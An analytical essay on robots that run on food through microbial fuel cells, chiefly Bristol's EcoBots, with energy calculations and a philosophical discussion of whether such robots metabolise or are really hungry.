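In 2000 Stuart Wilkinson of the University of South Florida presented Gastronome, a food-powered train also known as Chew-Chew. *E. coli* fed on refined sugar supplied electrons, which a synthetic chemical carried to fuel cells that charged a bank of nickel-cadmium batteries. According to the University of the West of England's *EcoBot I*, the train was about eight times as heavy as EcoBot I itself, which would be nearly eight kilograms. It charged for 18 hours to run for 15 minutes, so it moved only about 1.4 per cent of the time. It ran on a fixed track and so could not search for sugar.

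Meanwhile, a group in Bristol was working on SlugBot, a robot that would hunt slugs. Its arm could identify slugs and pick them up. The group planned to put the slugs in a digester, where bacteria would turn them into methane, and a fuel cell would then turn the methane into electricity. Melhuish and colleagues compare a shared digester like this to the nests of leafcutter ants, which carry home pieces of leaf, grow a fungus on them and eat the fungus.

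SlugBot caught slugs but does not seem to have run on them. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* reports that the arm worked well but the methane system would never produce enough energy for the robot to work on its own. UWE describes the slugs only as intended for a digester and says that this phase of the work has ended. The group might have given up on powering robots with food if one of its members had not read a paper about microbial fuel cells.

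EcoBot-I followed in 2003. It weighed 960 grams and carried eight of these cells and six capacitors, but no battery. The *E. coli* in its cells fed on refined sugar, and two light sensors steered the robot towards a lamp. It travelled 80 centimetres in 20 minutes, charging for about 30 seconds before each two-second burst of movement. That allows for about 37 bursts of roughly two centimetres each.

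The sugar supplied far more energy than the robot could use. Ieropoulos and colleagues report an output of about 37.2 joules at an efficiency of 1.56 per cent, which implies an input of about 2,400 joules. Melhuish and colleagues put the energy in sugar at 17 kilojoules per gram, so that input would come from about a seventh of a gram.

EcoBot-I depended on its builders for nearly everything except steering. They injected the sugar water and prepared the methylene blue that carried the electrons. At the cathode they used a ferricyanide solution instead of oxygen from the air. Ferricyanide takes up electrons and gradually runs out. Nothing removed the bacteria's waste, and The Engineer reports that it eventually poisoned the robot.

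### What eight flies paid for

EcoBot-II, unveiled in 2004, needed neither of the added chemicals. Its bacteria came from sewage sludge, which contains many species and produces its own sulphide, and its cathodes used oxygen from the air. It also ran on unprocessed food. The bacteria could digest a whole housefly, leaving only fibrous parts of the wings and legs.

Chitin, the material of an insect's outer skeleton, was a good fuel. In tests of eight purified foods, Melhuish and colleagues got 33 microwatts from a cell fed chitin and 10 from one fed starch.

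Using air made the robot slower at first. In bench tests, ferricyanide cells initially gave about twice as much power as air-cathode cells. After about a week, the ferricyanide cells were failing, while the air-cathode cells had improved. Air is therefore the better choice for a robot that has to work for a long time without fresh chemicals.

The researchers ran the robot on different fuels towards a lamp 50 centimetres away, and then let it run on flies until it stopped. The last two columns below are calculated from their published figures for the number of moves, the time taken and the energy released.

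| Fuel | Cathode | Moves | Hours | Minutes per move | Average power (microwatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Air | 38 | 15.3 | 24 | 44 |
| Rotten peach | Air | 38 | 7.7 | 12 | 88 |
| Flies | Air | 42 | 6.2 | 9 | 120 |
| Flies | Ferricyanide | 40 | 2.2 | 3 | 320 |
| Flies, until the robot stopped | Air | 150 | 264 | 106 | 10 |

Dividing the energy by the number of moves gives 0.063 or 0.064 joules for every run, so the capacitors must have released that much per move. Each burst lasted two or three seconds, during which the motors, temperature sensor and radio together used about 25 milliwatts, more than 150 times what the cells could supply.

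Eight cells at 20 microwatts each supply 160 microwatts, so they need 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, to collect 0.064 joules. In the short runs on flies, the robot actually took about nine minutes on average. In each burst it moved a little over a centimetre closer to the lamp, took one temperature reading and sent it by radio to a computer.

If we assume that EcoBot-II's capacitors charged and discharged between the same voltages as EcoBot-I's, the formula gives a total capacitance of about 0.03 farads. If we also assume that EcoBot-I's capacitors released the same 0.064 joules per burst as EcoBot-II's, its cells would have supplied about 2 milliwatts, 13 times as much as EcoBot-II's cells. That would explain why EcoBot-I was so much faster.

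During the long run, as the flies ran out, the robot made 150 moves in 264 hours, or about one every hour and three-quarters. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues report in *Artificial symbiosis* that these runs averaged 11 days and 2 metres, with a maximum of 12 days and 2.15 metres. The lamp was six metres away, so the robot never reached it.

Accounts of EcoBot-II often make it sound more active than this. The summary of Melhuish and colleagues' paper mentions 12 days of activity "approximately every 14 min", which would be more than 1,200 moves, but their results list only 150. *Artificial symbiosis* gives the 14-minute interval for the 50-centimetre runs, a closer match to the nine minutes in the table. The Engineer's figure of two weeks is also slightly too long.

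Burning a dried fly releases about 88 joules, so the eight flies contained about 700. The capacitors released 9.5 joules in total, or 1.35 per cent of that. One fly powered about 19 moves and 25 centimetres of travel. Single cells on the bench converted an average of 16 per cent of the energy in their flies into electricity, more than ten times the robot's percentage. Most of the loss evidently came from combining the cells and running the robot on them, rather than from the bacteria failing to digest flies.

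The flies' share of the 9.5 joules is harder to determine. Before each run, the researchers drained the cells through a resistor to use up food left in the sludge. They stopped when the current fell to 35 microamps, because draining the cells completely could have killed the bacteria. With the 2.7-kilohm resistor that Melhuish and colleagues describe, eight cells at that current would still have produced about 26 microwatts, more than the robot's average over the next 11 days. Feeding did raise the current, which would presumably have kept falling without food. But a run with drained, unfed cells would have shown how far the robot could travel on the food that remained in the sludge.

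People also helped during the run. For roughly the first five days, someone moistened each cathode every morning with three millilitres of artificial seawater. The cells also received 10 millilitres of rainwater a week to replace water lost through the membrane. Bristol Museums notes that EcoBot-II could not catch flies and had to be fed by hand. The run shows that flies can power a moving robot, but it is little evidence that a robot can keep itself supplied with them.

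### Did EcoBot-III sustain itself?

The next robot, EcoBot-III, was meant to handle its own food, water and waste. It looked like a three-tiered wedding cake with a fly trap on top. It had 48 smaller fuel cells in two tiers of 24. It weighed six kilograms and took around three years to build, according to *EcoBotIII* (2012), a release from the University of the West of England.

The robot moved along a steel track in a heated enclosure that the team called EcoWorld. *Artificial gut frees sewage-eating robot from humans*, a 2010 news report, describes the feeding cycle. When the robot touched a dispenser, the dispenser pumped partly processed sewage into the robot's inlet. A separate spout supplied fresh water to replace what evaporated at the cathodes. The sewage passed through the cells, collected in a trough and went round again so that the bacteria could extract more from it. Once a day,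 a pump that squeezed a tube in waves, like a bowel, pushed the undigested remains into a litter tray.

EcoBot-III is sometimes described as the first truly self-sustaining robot. The best evidence is a seven-day run that Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report in *EcoBot-III*. During that week the robot fetched food and water and got rid of its waste without human help. EcoBot-II needed someone to supply its food and water, and it had no way to get rid of its waste.

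However, people laid the robot's track, heated its enclosure to a suitable temperature and stocked its food dispenser. The dispenser held sewage from a treatment works at Saltford, near Bristol, along with minerals, salts and yeast extract. If the dispenser's pump ran on mains current, the robot's own energy budget would also omit the energy used to deliver its food. Someone had to keep refilling the dispenser, which was otherwise much like a robot vacuum cleaner's dock.

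The run ended when a mechanical pump broke, not because the bacteria failed, and someone had to intervene. UWE cites a stack of sludge-based fuel cells from 1991 that ran for five years. A robot with a digestive system also needs pumps and tubes, and EcoBot-III could not repair its own. The Register's *Boffins build R2-WEE-2* (2013) reported that the laboratory had built an artificial heart to pump urine to an EcoBot's fuel cells.

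EcoBot-III therefore had energetic autonomy for a week, in a place that people had built and stocked. It depended on people for its food supply, warmth and repairs, so "truly self-sustaining" is too strong a description. Bacteria did the digesting, and whether that digestion belonged to the robot is a separate question.

The seven-day run was on sludge. Catching flies would have been a harder test, and in 2010 the team still described a diet of flies as the next step. A rough energy budget shows the difficulty. The Engineer gives each cell's maximum sustained output as "50W", which must be a misprint for 50 microwatts, since 48 cells at 50 watts would supply 2,400 watts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. At 50 microwatts each, they supply 2.4 milliwatts, or about 207 joules a day.

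The 2010 report gives the efficiency of the cells as 1 per cent. At that rate, producing 207 joules a day would take about 240 flies a day. At 16 per cent, the efficiency of EcoBot-II's cells in bench tests, it would take about 15. These figures assume the cells work at full output all day, so the robot might need fewer. Even so, it would have to catch flies continually, whereas most of the eight flies in EcoBot-II's diet lasted for days.

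The robot would also have to gain more energy from food than it spent getting it. EcoBot-III moved about 21 centimetres a day, and Melhuish, who directed the laboratory, expected much of the energy from flies to go into powering the digestive system. He said this to reassure people who feared carnivorous robots, but it also described a limit on what the robot could do.

Ieropoulos told The Engineer how the team hoped to prove that a robot could live on flies. They would put the next robot, EcoBot-IV, in a closed arena with maggots, which would turn into flies for it to catch. They could calculate from the robot's starting energy when it would stop without food, then see whether it ran past that point. This would be a good test because it separates the energy the robot collects from the energy its builders put in. The design was apparently already finished, but slides by Ieropoulos that include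 data from 2017 still listed EcoBot-IV as ongoing.

Robert Finkelstein, who headed a military project called EATR, considered fuel cells inefficient and too slow. His robot would burn biomass in an engine, and he hoped it would travel 160 kilometres on 60 kilograms of fuel. At the time of the 2010 report, his team had yet to assemble and test it. Ieropoulos replied that bacteria can use waste water, which does not burn easily. Burning suits a vehicle that can collect dry wood or leaves, but would be little use to one that has to run on waste water.

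### Robots that float in their food

A robot that floats in dirty water has food all around it. In 2015 a Bristol team that included Ieropoulos presented Row-bot, modelled on the water boatman, an insect that rows itself through ponds. It had a soft mouth, a paddle and a fuel cell that served as its stomach. It was meant to open its mouth and row forward to take in water, close its mouth while bacteria in the fuel cell digested what the water contained, and then row to a fresh patch.

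The team reported that the fuel cell could produce more energy than the rowing required. Any foraging robot has to meet this condition, and it is easier to meet on water, where slow paddling is enough to move the robot and bring in food. Only a long run on a real pond could show whether the surplus lasts when food is scarce, the water is cold or weeds block the mouth.

Storing energy would help with some of these problems. *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (2016) notes that some soft robots move in response to light or nearby chemicals but don't store energy for times when it is scarce. The paper also discusses salps, barrel-shaped sea animals that draw water in at one end and push it out at the other. A robot built this way could take in fuel with each swimming stroke.

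In 2024, engineers led by Seokheun Choi at Binghamton University in New York State described small water robots that skim across the surface like insects and draw power from bacteria they carry. One side of a membrane attracts water and the other repels it, which lets nutrients in and keeps them there. The bacteria form spores when food is scarce and become active again when it returns. Dormant spores need almost no food, so the power supply could in principle survive a shortage that would kill other bacteria.

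The Binghamton team reported an output of close to one milliwatt, about six times what EcoBot-II's eight cells supplied but less than half of what EcoBot-III's 48 cells would produce at full output. The robot is meant to carry sensors over the ocean, and the team still had to find out which bacteria would cope best there. We can't tell from laboratory output how long such a robot could feed itself at sea, where salt, waves and growth on the membrane could all stop it.

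Even with more power, a robot might still have to wait to collect energy, because its designer may use the extra power for a larger body or better sensors. Scientific American reported that the Bristol team hoped to make EcoBot-IV smaller and more powerful. Waiting may not matter much for a monitoring robot. One that measures a lake's temperature once an hour can collect energy for the other 59 minutes.

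No robot reported by 2026 seems to have fetched its own food and water for longer than EcoBot-III did in 2010. Devices that stay in one place have lasted longer. The slides by Ieropoulos that list EcoBot-IV as unfinished also show work on biosensors, with a figure of 250 days of continuous operation. A sensor fixed in a stream of waste water gets its food from the stream and needs no power to move.

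## Whose metabolism is it when bacteria do the digesting?

EcoBot-II's builders described it in two ways that are hard to reconcile. *EcoBot-II* (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, 2005) has the subtitle "An artificial agent with a natural metabolism", which suggests that the robot metabolises. In their summary of the paper, they say that the robot shows "a primitive form of artificial symbiosis". Symbiosis is a close, lasting association between different species, so this suggests two partners, only one of which may be metabolising. In 2003 Ieropoulos and colleagues had used a third description, "an artificial metabolic system".

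We could say that the robot metabolises, that the bacteria metabolise and the robot draws current from them, or that the two together form one larger system that metabolises. The wording matters because the bacteria take in food, grow, repair themselves, divide and die, while the robot's motors and circuits do none of these things.

### Removing one partner

One way to find out which part does the metabolising is to remove each part in turn. Researchers looking for a way to detect life on other planets have tried removing the microbes. In *Microbial Fuel Cells Applied to the Metabolically-Based Detection of Extraterrestrial Life* (2010), fuel cells with live cultures produced much more current than those with the same kind of liquid but no microbes, and ordinary soil produced much more than sterilised soil. Most of the current therefore depended on living microbes, although a small current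 doesn't prove that anything is alive, because other chemical reactions can also pass electrons to an electrode.

Taking away the robot makes much less difference. Before each run, EcoBot-II's builders drained its fuel cells by letting the bacteria drive current through a resistor for about 24 hours, with no robot attached. Some of the bacteria's activity continues even when nothing is connected. Ieropoulos and colleagues report that the longer a sludge-based cell stood disconnected, the bigger the burst of energy when they reconnected it, because the bacteria had gone on producing sulphide. They thought a robot designed to exploit this might perform up to ten times better.

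The same division of labour appears while an EcoBot stands idle and its capacitors refill. Only the bacteria are metabolising then, whereas all of an animal's living cells go on metabolising while it rests.

This favours the view that the bacteria metabolise and the robot draws current from them. But someone who thinks the robot metabolises could call the test unfair. A cow's metabolism also takes place in its cells, and we don't say that the cells metabolise while the cow just draws on them. If the bacteria are parts of the robot, as cells are parts of a cow, perhaps the robot metabolises through them.

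### Cows and their microbes

Cows depend on bacteria too. A cow makes no enzymes that break down cellulose, the tough material in grass. Microbes in its rumen, the largest chamber of its stomach, ferment the grass and release fatty acids, including acetate. The cow absorbs these and gets most of its energy from them. An animal can therefore rely on microbes for digestion and still have a metabolism of its own.

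The cow's muscle cells extract energy from acetate and use it to contract and to replace their own proteins, and its udder cells build acetate into milk fat. In an EcoBot, the bacteria extract the energy and the robot receives only a current, which turns a motor. Nothing from the fly becomes part of the motor or repairs it. Metabolism in Boden's strong sense includes building and maintaining a body, and in an EcoBot only the bacteria do that.

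| | Cow and rumen microbes | EcoBot and bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| What the microbes supply | Fatty acids and other nutrients | Electrons |
| What the host does with it | Powers its cells and builds tissue | Powers motors and circuits |
| If the microbes die | The cow uses up its reserves and may starve | The robot stops and its parts remain |
| What people can do | Add rumen fluid from a healthy cow | Add fresh sludge |
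| If the host fails | The microbes ferment what is left in the carcass | The bacteria use up the food in the cells |

A vet can treat a cow by giving it rumen fluid from another animal, much as an engineer can restart an EcoBot with new sludge. But the vet has to act in time, because the cow's cells die if they go without energy for too long, while the robot's motors can go without power for years and still work.

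*Research Trends and Future Perspectives in Marine Biomimicking Robotics*, a survey of robots modelled on sea animals, also denies that power from microbial fuel cells is equivalent to metabolism, because it is not spread throughout the robot's structure. If the objection is about where the energy goes, it is weak, since wires carry current around a robot much as blood carries fuel around a cow. The objection is stronger if it is about how the energy is used, because blood brings fuel to cells that have their own metabolism, whereas the wires lead to a motor that has none.

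Mitochondria, the structures inside animal cells that extract most of the energy from food, are a harder case because they descend from bacteria that once lived independently. If mitochondria can be part of a cow's own metabolism, why can't an EcoBot's bacteria be part of the robot's?

The bacteria's metabolism might count as the robot's if the two became as closely integrated as a cow's cells and their mitochondria. The cow's cells now carry most of the genes that the mitochondria need and make most of their proteins. Mitochondria cannot live independently, and the energy they release helps to build the cells around them. An EcoBot's bacteria, by contrast, came from a sewage works and could live in one again. The robot and its bacteria make none of each other's parts.

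### What the robot gives back

The bacteria supply the robot with current. Ieropoulos and Melhuish (2018) write in *Energy and metabolism* that the robot, in return, feeds the bacteria and removes their waste. They call such machines SymBots, short for symbiotic robots.

This description does not fit the first two EcoBots, because people had to feed their bacteria. In their paper on EcoBot-II, Ieropoulos and colleagues present a regular flow of food and waste as part of the "ultimate design", not as something the robot already had.

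EcoBot-II gave its bacteria an oxygen-free place to live. This mattered because many of the useful bacteria in the sludge were inactive when it arrived. When the researchers added nutrients and removed the oxygen, the culture's performance nearly doubled. But people, not the robot, prepared and looked after the culture, so "symbiosis" was still mostly an aim.

EcoBot-III came much closer. Current from its bacteria moved the robot to its dispenser and helped to circulate the sewage that fed them. The bacteria therefore helped to power the machine that kept them alive, whereas the fish in an aquarium do not power its pump.

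A breakdown in this exchange would affect the robot and the bacteria differently. If the bacteria stopped producing current, the robot would stop too, but its frame, motors and circuits would survive. If the robot stopped, the bacteria would receive no more food and their waste would build up. Ieropoulos and colleagues consider the loss of food the more serious problem, because their cultures can tolerate poor conditions for a long time. Bacteria that go unfed for long enough will still die, and feeding cannot revive a dead culture. However, the bacteria depend on the robot for survival only while they are shut inside it.

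We can reasonably call EcoBot-III and its bacteria one system when the subject is energy, because neither the current nor the food supply would last long without the other. It is less clear that they have one metabolism. A shepherd and a flock can depend on each other for food and protection without becoming a single organism. EcoBot-III's current also could only drive its pump, not repair it.

Some researchers want to integrate the bacteria and the robot more closely. *Microbial Fuel Cell Based Thermosensor for Robotic Applications* describes a long-term plan for a "living bio-robotic organism" between a mouse and a rat in size. The first step is to use microbial fuel cells as temperature sensors, so that the bacteria would help with sensing as well as supply power. Even in this plan, the energy for self-maintenance comes from the metabolism of the biological component. Having bacteria do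 more of the robot's work would make the two more dependent on each other, but it wouldn't make the mechanical parts alive.

### Does any robot look after its bacteria?

The EcoBots had little ability to notice when their bacteria were unwell and do something about it, as a good shepherd does with a sick sheep. A healthy culture charges the capacitors faster, so the capacitor voltage that set off each burst of movement did depend on the bacteria. But charging might be slow because the bacteria were hungry, the cathode was dry or the room was cold, and the voltage didn't show which.

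When EcoBot-II's capacitors charged slowly, the robot waited longer. Waiting helps if the bacteria still have food, but if they have run out, it leaves them hungrier. EcoBot-III could fetch food and empty its waste, but as its builders describe the cycle, neither action depended on a measurement of the bacteria's condition.

EvoBot, a laboratory robot that handles liquids, did respond to the bacteria, monitoring the output of microbial fuel cells and feeding them accordingly. *The next generation of microbial fuel cells*, a report from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, states that feeding at the right time cut the cultures' maturation time from four weeks to six days. The improvement could differ elsewhere, because maturation times vary. Theodosiou's *Optimisation of Microbial Fuel Cells (MFCs) through bacterial-robot interaction* gives a maturation time of up to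 three months with conventional methods.

CORDIS adds that the cultures could produce enough energy to power another robot. EvoBot did not run on that energy itself, so it would have kept running if it had let the bacteria starve. A robot that both monitored its bacteria and depended on them would need a feeding system like EvoBot's on board, powered by the cells it was feeding, and no EcoBot seems to have had one.

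### Evolving a robot around a fuel cell

Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues (2010), including several of EcoBot's builders, explored this possibility in *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations* by giving a simulated robot a mathematical model of a microbial fuel cell. The moisture of the cathode and the chemical energy in the food at the anode had to stay within workable limits. Both are good candidates for essential variables in Ashby's sense, at least for the robot's activity. The food matters more to the bacteria, because they eventually starve without it, whereas a dry cathode mainly stops the current.

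The researchers used artificial evolution to develop the robot's controller, without writing a separate rule for choosing between food and water. In the successful robots, the amounts of food and water influenced what the robot did next. The researchers also compared robots that moved continuously with robots that moved in bursts, as the real EcoBots did, and found that both could keep the fuel cells working.

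Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues added vision in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (2010). They argued that earlier research had studied either how robots get energy or how they choose what to do, and they wanted one robot that did both. Their robot was simulated in three dimensions and faced a two-resource problem, presumably involving food and water, which the fuel cells needed.

A simulated batch of fuel cells provided information about the state of the robot's body. An artificial neural network called an E-GasNet combined this with information from a camera that the robot could move. In a GasNet, some units release a simulated gas that spreads and changes how other units respond, so a change in one part of the network can have a slow, widespread effect. This is useful for something like hunger, which should influence many actions over a long period.

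The researchers again used artificial evolution to shape the controller. Two strategies kept the robot going, and both involved regular cycles of activity that the researchers describe as "motivationlike states". *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, a review by Valenzo, Ciria and colleagues (2022), explains that the fuel cells' constraints allowed the robots to evolve anticipatory camera movements, panning and tilting to prepare for what they would need instead of only reacting to what was in view.

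The researchers then changed the properties of the simulated metabolism and compared the robots' performance with that under the conditions in which they had evolved. The robots' ability to anticipate suffered even when the researchers made the constraints much looser. Lowe and colleagues conclude that grounding a robot's motivation in its energy supply is critical to adaptivity and cognition.

A looser constraint could do harm. Suppose moisture falls by two points a minute, and a robot has evolved to look for water whenever moisture falls by at least eight points in five minutes. Moisture falls by ten points in that time, so the robot looks for water. If the experimenter halves the rate of drying, moisture falls by only five points, and the robot doesn't look, even though it has more time to find water.

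The result is therefore good evidence that the robots had come to rely on their fuel cells' particular behaviour, but weaker evidence that anticipation requires a demanding metabolism. A controller tuned to one set of conditions often does badly in another, whether the change affects its fuel cells, its camera or the grip of its wheels. A better test would be to evolve new robots under the looser constraints from the start. If they anticipated just as well, the original robots' trouble would have come from the sudden change, and a tight energy supply would not be necessary for anticipation.

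Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke continued this work in *Towards metabolic robotics* (2013), whose subtitle calls the modelled combination of robot and microbes a "bio-mechatronic symbiont". The phrase suits a robot with real bacteria on board, but the 2010 simulations had no bacteria, and nothing in them metabolised. The fuel cell, moisture and food levels were all simulated. The model could still represent how a real fuel cell's output rises and falls, and so help engineers design a controller for a future EcoBot.

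## What does a real battery add to a hunger value in software?

Many "hungry" robots have real motors and a real battery, but their programs act on a number unrelated to the battery's charge. In a clear example by Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero of the University of Hertfordshire, two small Lego robots competed for food and heat.

### Competing for food and heat

Avila-García and Cañamero's paper in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Agents that Want and Like* (2005) describes a walled arena one metre square. Bright patches on the floor counted as heat and dark patches as food. Each robot's program kept two variables, temperature and energy, each with an ideal value of 100. If either fell to 0, the robot was "dead".

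The program ran through its loop every 260 milliseconds, and each behaviour changed the variables by fixed amounts.

| Behaviour | Temperature | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, or avoiding an obstacle | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Warming up on a bright patch | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Feeding on a dark patch | −0.3 | +1.0 |

If these changes apply once per loop, a robot that starts with both variables at 100 and finds nothing will die after 500 loops, or 130 seconds. To keep both levels steady, it has to spend about 18 per cent of its time on each kind of patch.

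The robot chose between food and heat by calculating a motivation for each:

m = d + αdc

Here d is the deficit on a scale from 0 to 1, c is the strength of the cue from the floor, and α sets how much the cue counts. Suppose the robot stands on food, with a food cue of 0.8, an energy deficit of 0.5 and a temperature deficit of 0.6. With α at 1, the motivation is 0.9 to feed and 0.6 to warm up, so the robot feeds. With α at 0, it leaves to look for heat. The deficit also counts on its own, so the motivation persists when no patch is in sight, whereas it vanishes under McFarland and Spier's rule without an ambient cue.

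This worked for a single robot, but two robots interfered with each other. A robot could keep consuming one resource until the lack of the other killed it, and its rival could push it off a patch before it had finished. Avila-García and Cañamero therefore added a simulated hormone, whose level rose when either variable approached 0 and when the rival was near. A higher level reduced α, so a robot in danger gave less weight to the patch it was on. (The printed formula for α has "min" where it needs "max".) The hormone also made the program ignore the bumpers when the robot faced its rival and its own variables were safe, so the robot pushed its rival instead of backing away.

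Avila-García and Cañamero ran 16 trials of about five minutes each and report that the hormone restored stable cycles of feeding and warming up. A robot on a patch would leave it to drive straight at an approaching rival. On contact, it pushed if its variables were safe and turned away if they weren't. They note that an observer might call this aggression and fear. Their 2005 paper gives no count of deaths because it describes the behaviour in words and refers readers to a paper from the previous year for the measurements.

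The competition was partly physical, since one robot shoved the other off the patch. But the dark floor supplied no energy. When a robot "fed", its energy variable rose while its actual batteries drained, and a robot could "die" with its batteries nearly full.

A second experiment added a variable called integrity, which stood for the state of the robot's tissue. A predator robot chased this one, the prey, and bumped into a wire ring around it. The collisions were real, but the injury was only a drop in the integrity value, which the prey could restore by going to a "nest". The hormone made the integrity deficit look larger than it was, by up to half the full scale, for some time after the predator had gone out of sight. The prey spent more time in the nest, interrupted its meals more often and maintained its variables better. A reading that exaggerates a deficit can therefore improve a robot's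 behaviour.

### Keeping the real battery out of the experiment

*Hedonic quality or reward?* (Lewis and Cañamero, 2016) reports death counts for a later robot, a small humanoid called a Nao, with simulated energy and hydration. It "ate" by reaching towards red plastic balls and "drank" by reaching towards green ones. Its energy and hydration deficits each rose by 0.4 points a second, and the robot was dead if either passed 100. In the harder of two arenas, a box stood between the food and the drink. Each run lasted six minutes unless the robot died first.

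| Weight given to cues (α) | Deaths in 10 runs | Average discomfort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 65.7 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 52.8 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 50.6 |
| Varied by a simulated "pleasure" hormone | 5 | 61.9 |

The discomfort score, which combines the two deficits, was lowest with α at 0.6, but four of the ten runs at that setting ended in death, compared with two of ten at 0.35. A robot that responds strongly to whatever it can see tends to keep topping up the smaller deficit while the larger one approaches its limit. With so few runs, the difference in deaths could easily be chance, but this explanation fits the wider gap between the two deficits at the higher setting.

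The Nao also had a real battery, which the researchers recharged regularly, and they let the joints cool between runs. In the first experiment, they said this was to avoid differences in how the sensors and motors worked. This was good practice, because they wanted to compare ways of choosing between food and drink, and a weak battery would have confused the comparison. It also means that, although the experiment was about survival, the researchers maintained the only supply that could actually have run out.

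### Replacing the battery with a cable

A thought experiment can isolate what the battery contributes. A robot drives to its charger when its battery gauge reads 20 per cent. An experimenter replaces the battery with a power cable light and long enough not to hinder the robot, then feeds the same controller a simulated reading that falls as a battery's charge would and rises while the robot stands at the charger.

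On an ordinary day the robot behaves as before. It works, returns to the charger at 20 per cent, waits there and leaves again. The controller receives the same numbers and sends the same commands, so nobody could detect the substitution by watching the robot's route.

The two robots behave differently when something goes wrong. If someone locks the door to the charging room, the robot with a battery eventually stops in the corridor, while the robot with a simulated reading keeps driving after the reading falls to zero. If someone pulls out the second robot's power cable, it stops at once, even with a reading of 80 per cent. It still needs energy, but its trips to the charger don't supply any.

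If a programmer added a rule that cut the power when the simulated reading reached zero, the locked door would stop both robots.

Grey Walter's tortoise, Elsie, differs from both. A low battery was supposed to weaken its valves and so change its response to light, without a gauge to measure the charge. The three arrangements compare as follows.

| | Number in software, power from a cable | Gauge on a real battery | Low battery alters the circuit |
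|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot reach its charger | The number falls to zero and the robot drives on | The robot runs flat and stops | The robot runs flat and stops |
| Someone resets the reading to full | The robot goes to the charger later | The robot goes later and may run flat on the way | There is no reading to reset |
| What changes as energy runs low | Whatever the program specifies | Whatever the program specifies, plus the effects of low voltage | Whatever low voltage does to the parts |

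### What the physical battery does

A real battery runs out whether or not the program registers it. Suppose a robot has an 80 watt-hour battery, draws 25 watts and works half an hour's drive from its charger. If its gauge is accurate, the robot turns back with 16 watt-hours left, enough for 38 minutes of driving. If the gauge reads ten percentage points too high, the robot turns back with only 8 watt-hours and stops after 19 minutes, 11 minutes short of the charger. For the robot on the cable, the same error only delays the trip.

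A low battery can also affect several parts of a robot at once. A motor connected directly to the battery turns more slowly as the voltage falls, a sensor may give different readings, and the computer may restart. One part's demand can cause another's failure, because a battery's voltage drops when it delivers a large current:

V = V₀ − IR

V₀ is the voltage with nothing connected, I is the current and R is the battery's internal resistance. Suppose R is 0.3 ohms, the motors draw 4 amps as they start, and the computer needs at least 5.5 volts. Starting the motors then lowers the battery's voltage by 1.2 volts. A full battery at 8.4 volts drops to 7.2, and the computer keeps running. A nearly empty one at 6.6 volts drops to 5.4, and the computer restarts. Once running again, it detects the low charge and starts the motors for the trip home, which causes another restart. The robot may never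 leave the spot, although its battery still holds some energy and its program contains the right rule.

This failure can occur without anyone programming or anticipating it. To reproduce it on the cable, a programmer would have to model the battery's resistance, the motors' starting current and the voltage at which the computer fails, and then make the simulated battery interrupt the real computer. A simulation includes only the effects its makers put in and those that follow from them. The physical robot is also subject to effects that nobody modelled, and some might help, such as the stalling of the steering motor, which Fletcher thought could let a tortoise into its hutch.

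How much of this a real battery adds depends on how the robot is built. Many robots have a regulator that holds the voltage to the electronics steady until the battery is almost empty, and a protection circuit that then disconnects the battery. Such a robot sees and computes just as well at 25 per cent charge as at 90. This makes it more reliable, but also more like the robot on the cable with a rule that cuts the power at zero. The main remaining differences are that its battery can run out when the gauge is wrong, and that going to the charger actually refills it.

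### Why does the controller seek charge?

The robot goes to the charger at 20 per cent because a designer wrote that rule. Another designer could reverse it, so that the robot drove away from the charger whenever the reading was low. The battery would then run flat sooner, but running flat would not correct the program. Ashby's homeostat changed its connections when a variable left its limits, whereas a robot with a fixed rule stops when its battery is flat and repeats the mistake after someone recharges it.

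When a robot's battery runs out, the motors stop and no edit to the program will start them. The failure is real in that sense, but it doesn't follow that the robot has lost anything of value to it, any more than a torch has when its batteries go flat.

### Searle's storm and Pattee's realizations

In his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle made the best-known objection to confusing a simulated process with a real one. He pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave them wet, so nobody should assume that a simulation of understanding understands. A program can simulate a process by producing the right outputs from the right inputs, but duplicating the process requires the powers that bring about its effects.

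Howard Pattee, a physicist who worked on the theory of life, made a similar distinction in 1989 between simulation and realization. A simulation represents a system in symbols, and people judge it by how well it matches the original. A realization is a physical system that performs the function itself. Even a crude aeroplane might carry someone to Paris, which a flight simulator cannot do, however closely it may match an aeroplane's behaviour.

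Both distinctions are more useful when applied to processes than to whole machines. In the Lego experiment, the robots realized movement and pushing, and simulated feeding, injury and death. The robot on the cable likewise realizes driving and simulates running down. Restoring the battery makes both running down and recharging real, because the trip to the charger now supplies the power that it only appeared to supply before.

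Searle's argument gives less support to the battery than it may seem to. He rejected the suggestion that a computer could understand if it were put inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, because the camera would only give the program more symbols to manipulate by its rules. A battery gauge supplies one more symbol of the same kind. On his view, then, a robot with a real battery really runs out of energy, but this is no reason to think that its controller is really hungry.

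### Does only the organisation matter?

Functionalists hold that a state counts as hunger because of its causes and effects. A lack of energy produces the state, the state leads to a search for food, and eating ends it. Nerve cells play this role in a rat, but transistors could play it in a robot. Functionalists can point out that the simulated reading is also a physical state, since it consists of electric charges in a memory chip. If the controller behaves identically on the cable, they may say, the substitution has changed the material but nothing important.

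This reply is right about the controller, which is organised the same way in both robots from the reading to the motor commands. However, the job described above extends beyond the controller. It begins when the robot runs short of energy and ends when it has recharged. The robot on the cable never runs short. Its low reading comes from a timer or a model, and visiting the charger doesn't change its actual supply. A functionalist who includes the whole loop in the job can therefore agree that the cable removed something, without conceding that material matters.

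If an engineer replaces the battery with a capacitor, or with a fuel tank and generator, the robot can still run out of energy, and it can still prevent that by going to the right kind of station. Its activity therefore still depends on what it does about its energy. The cable removes that dependence. Searle could also accept that the battery is replaceable, because he never claimed that only one material can duplicate a process.

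The two sides disagree about a robot that exists entirely in software, along with its battery, its charger and the corridor between them. The loop is complete, because if the robot doesn't reach the charger, its battery empties and it stops, even if its gauge reads full. A functionalist can say that nothing important is missing. Searle and Pattee would answer that no energy has run out anywhere, and Boden likewise refuses to count a simulated energy budget as a real one.

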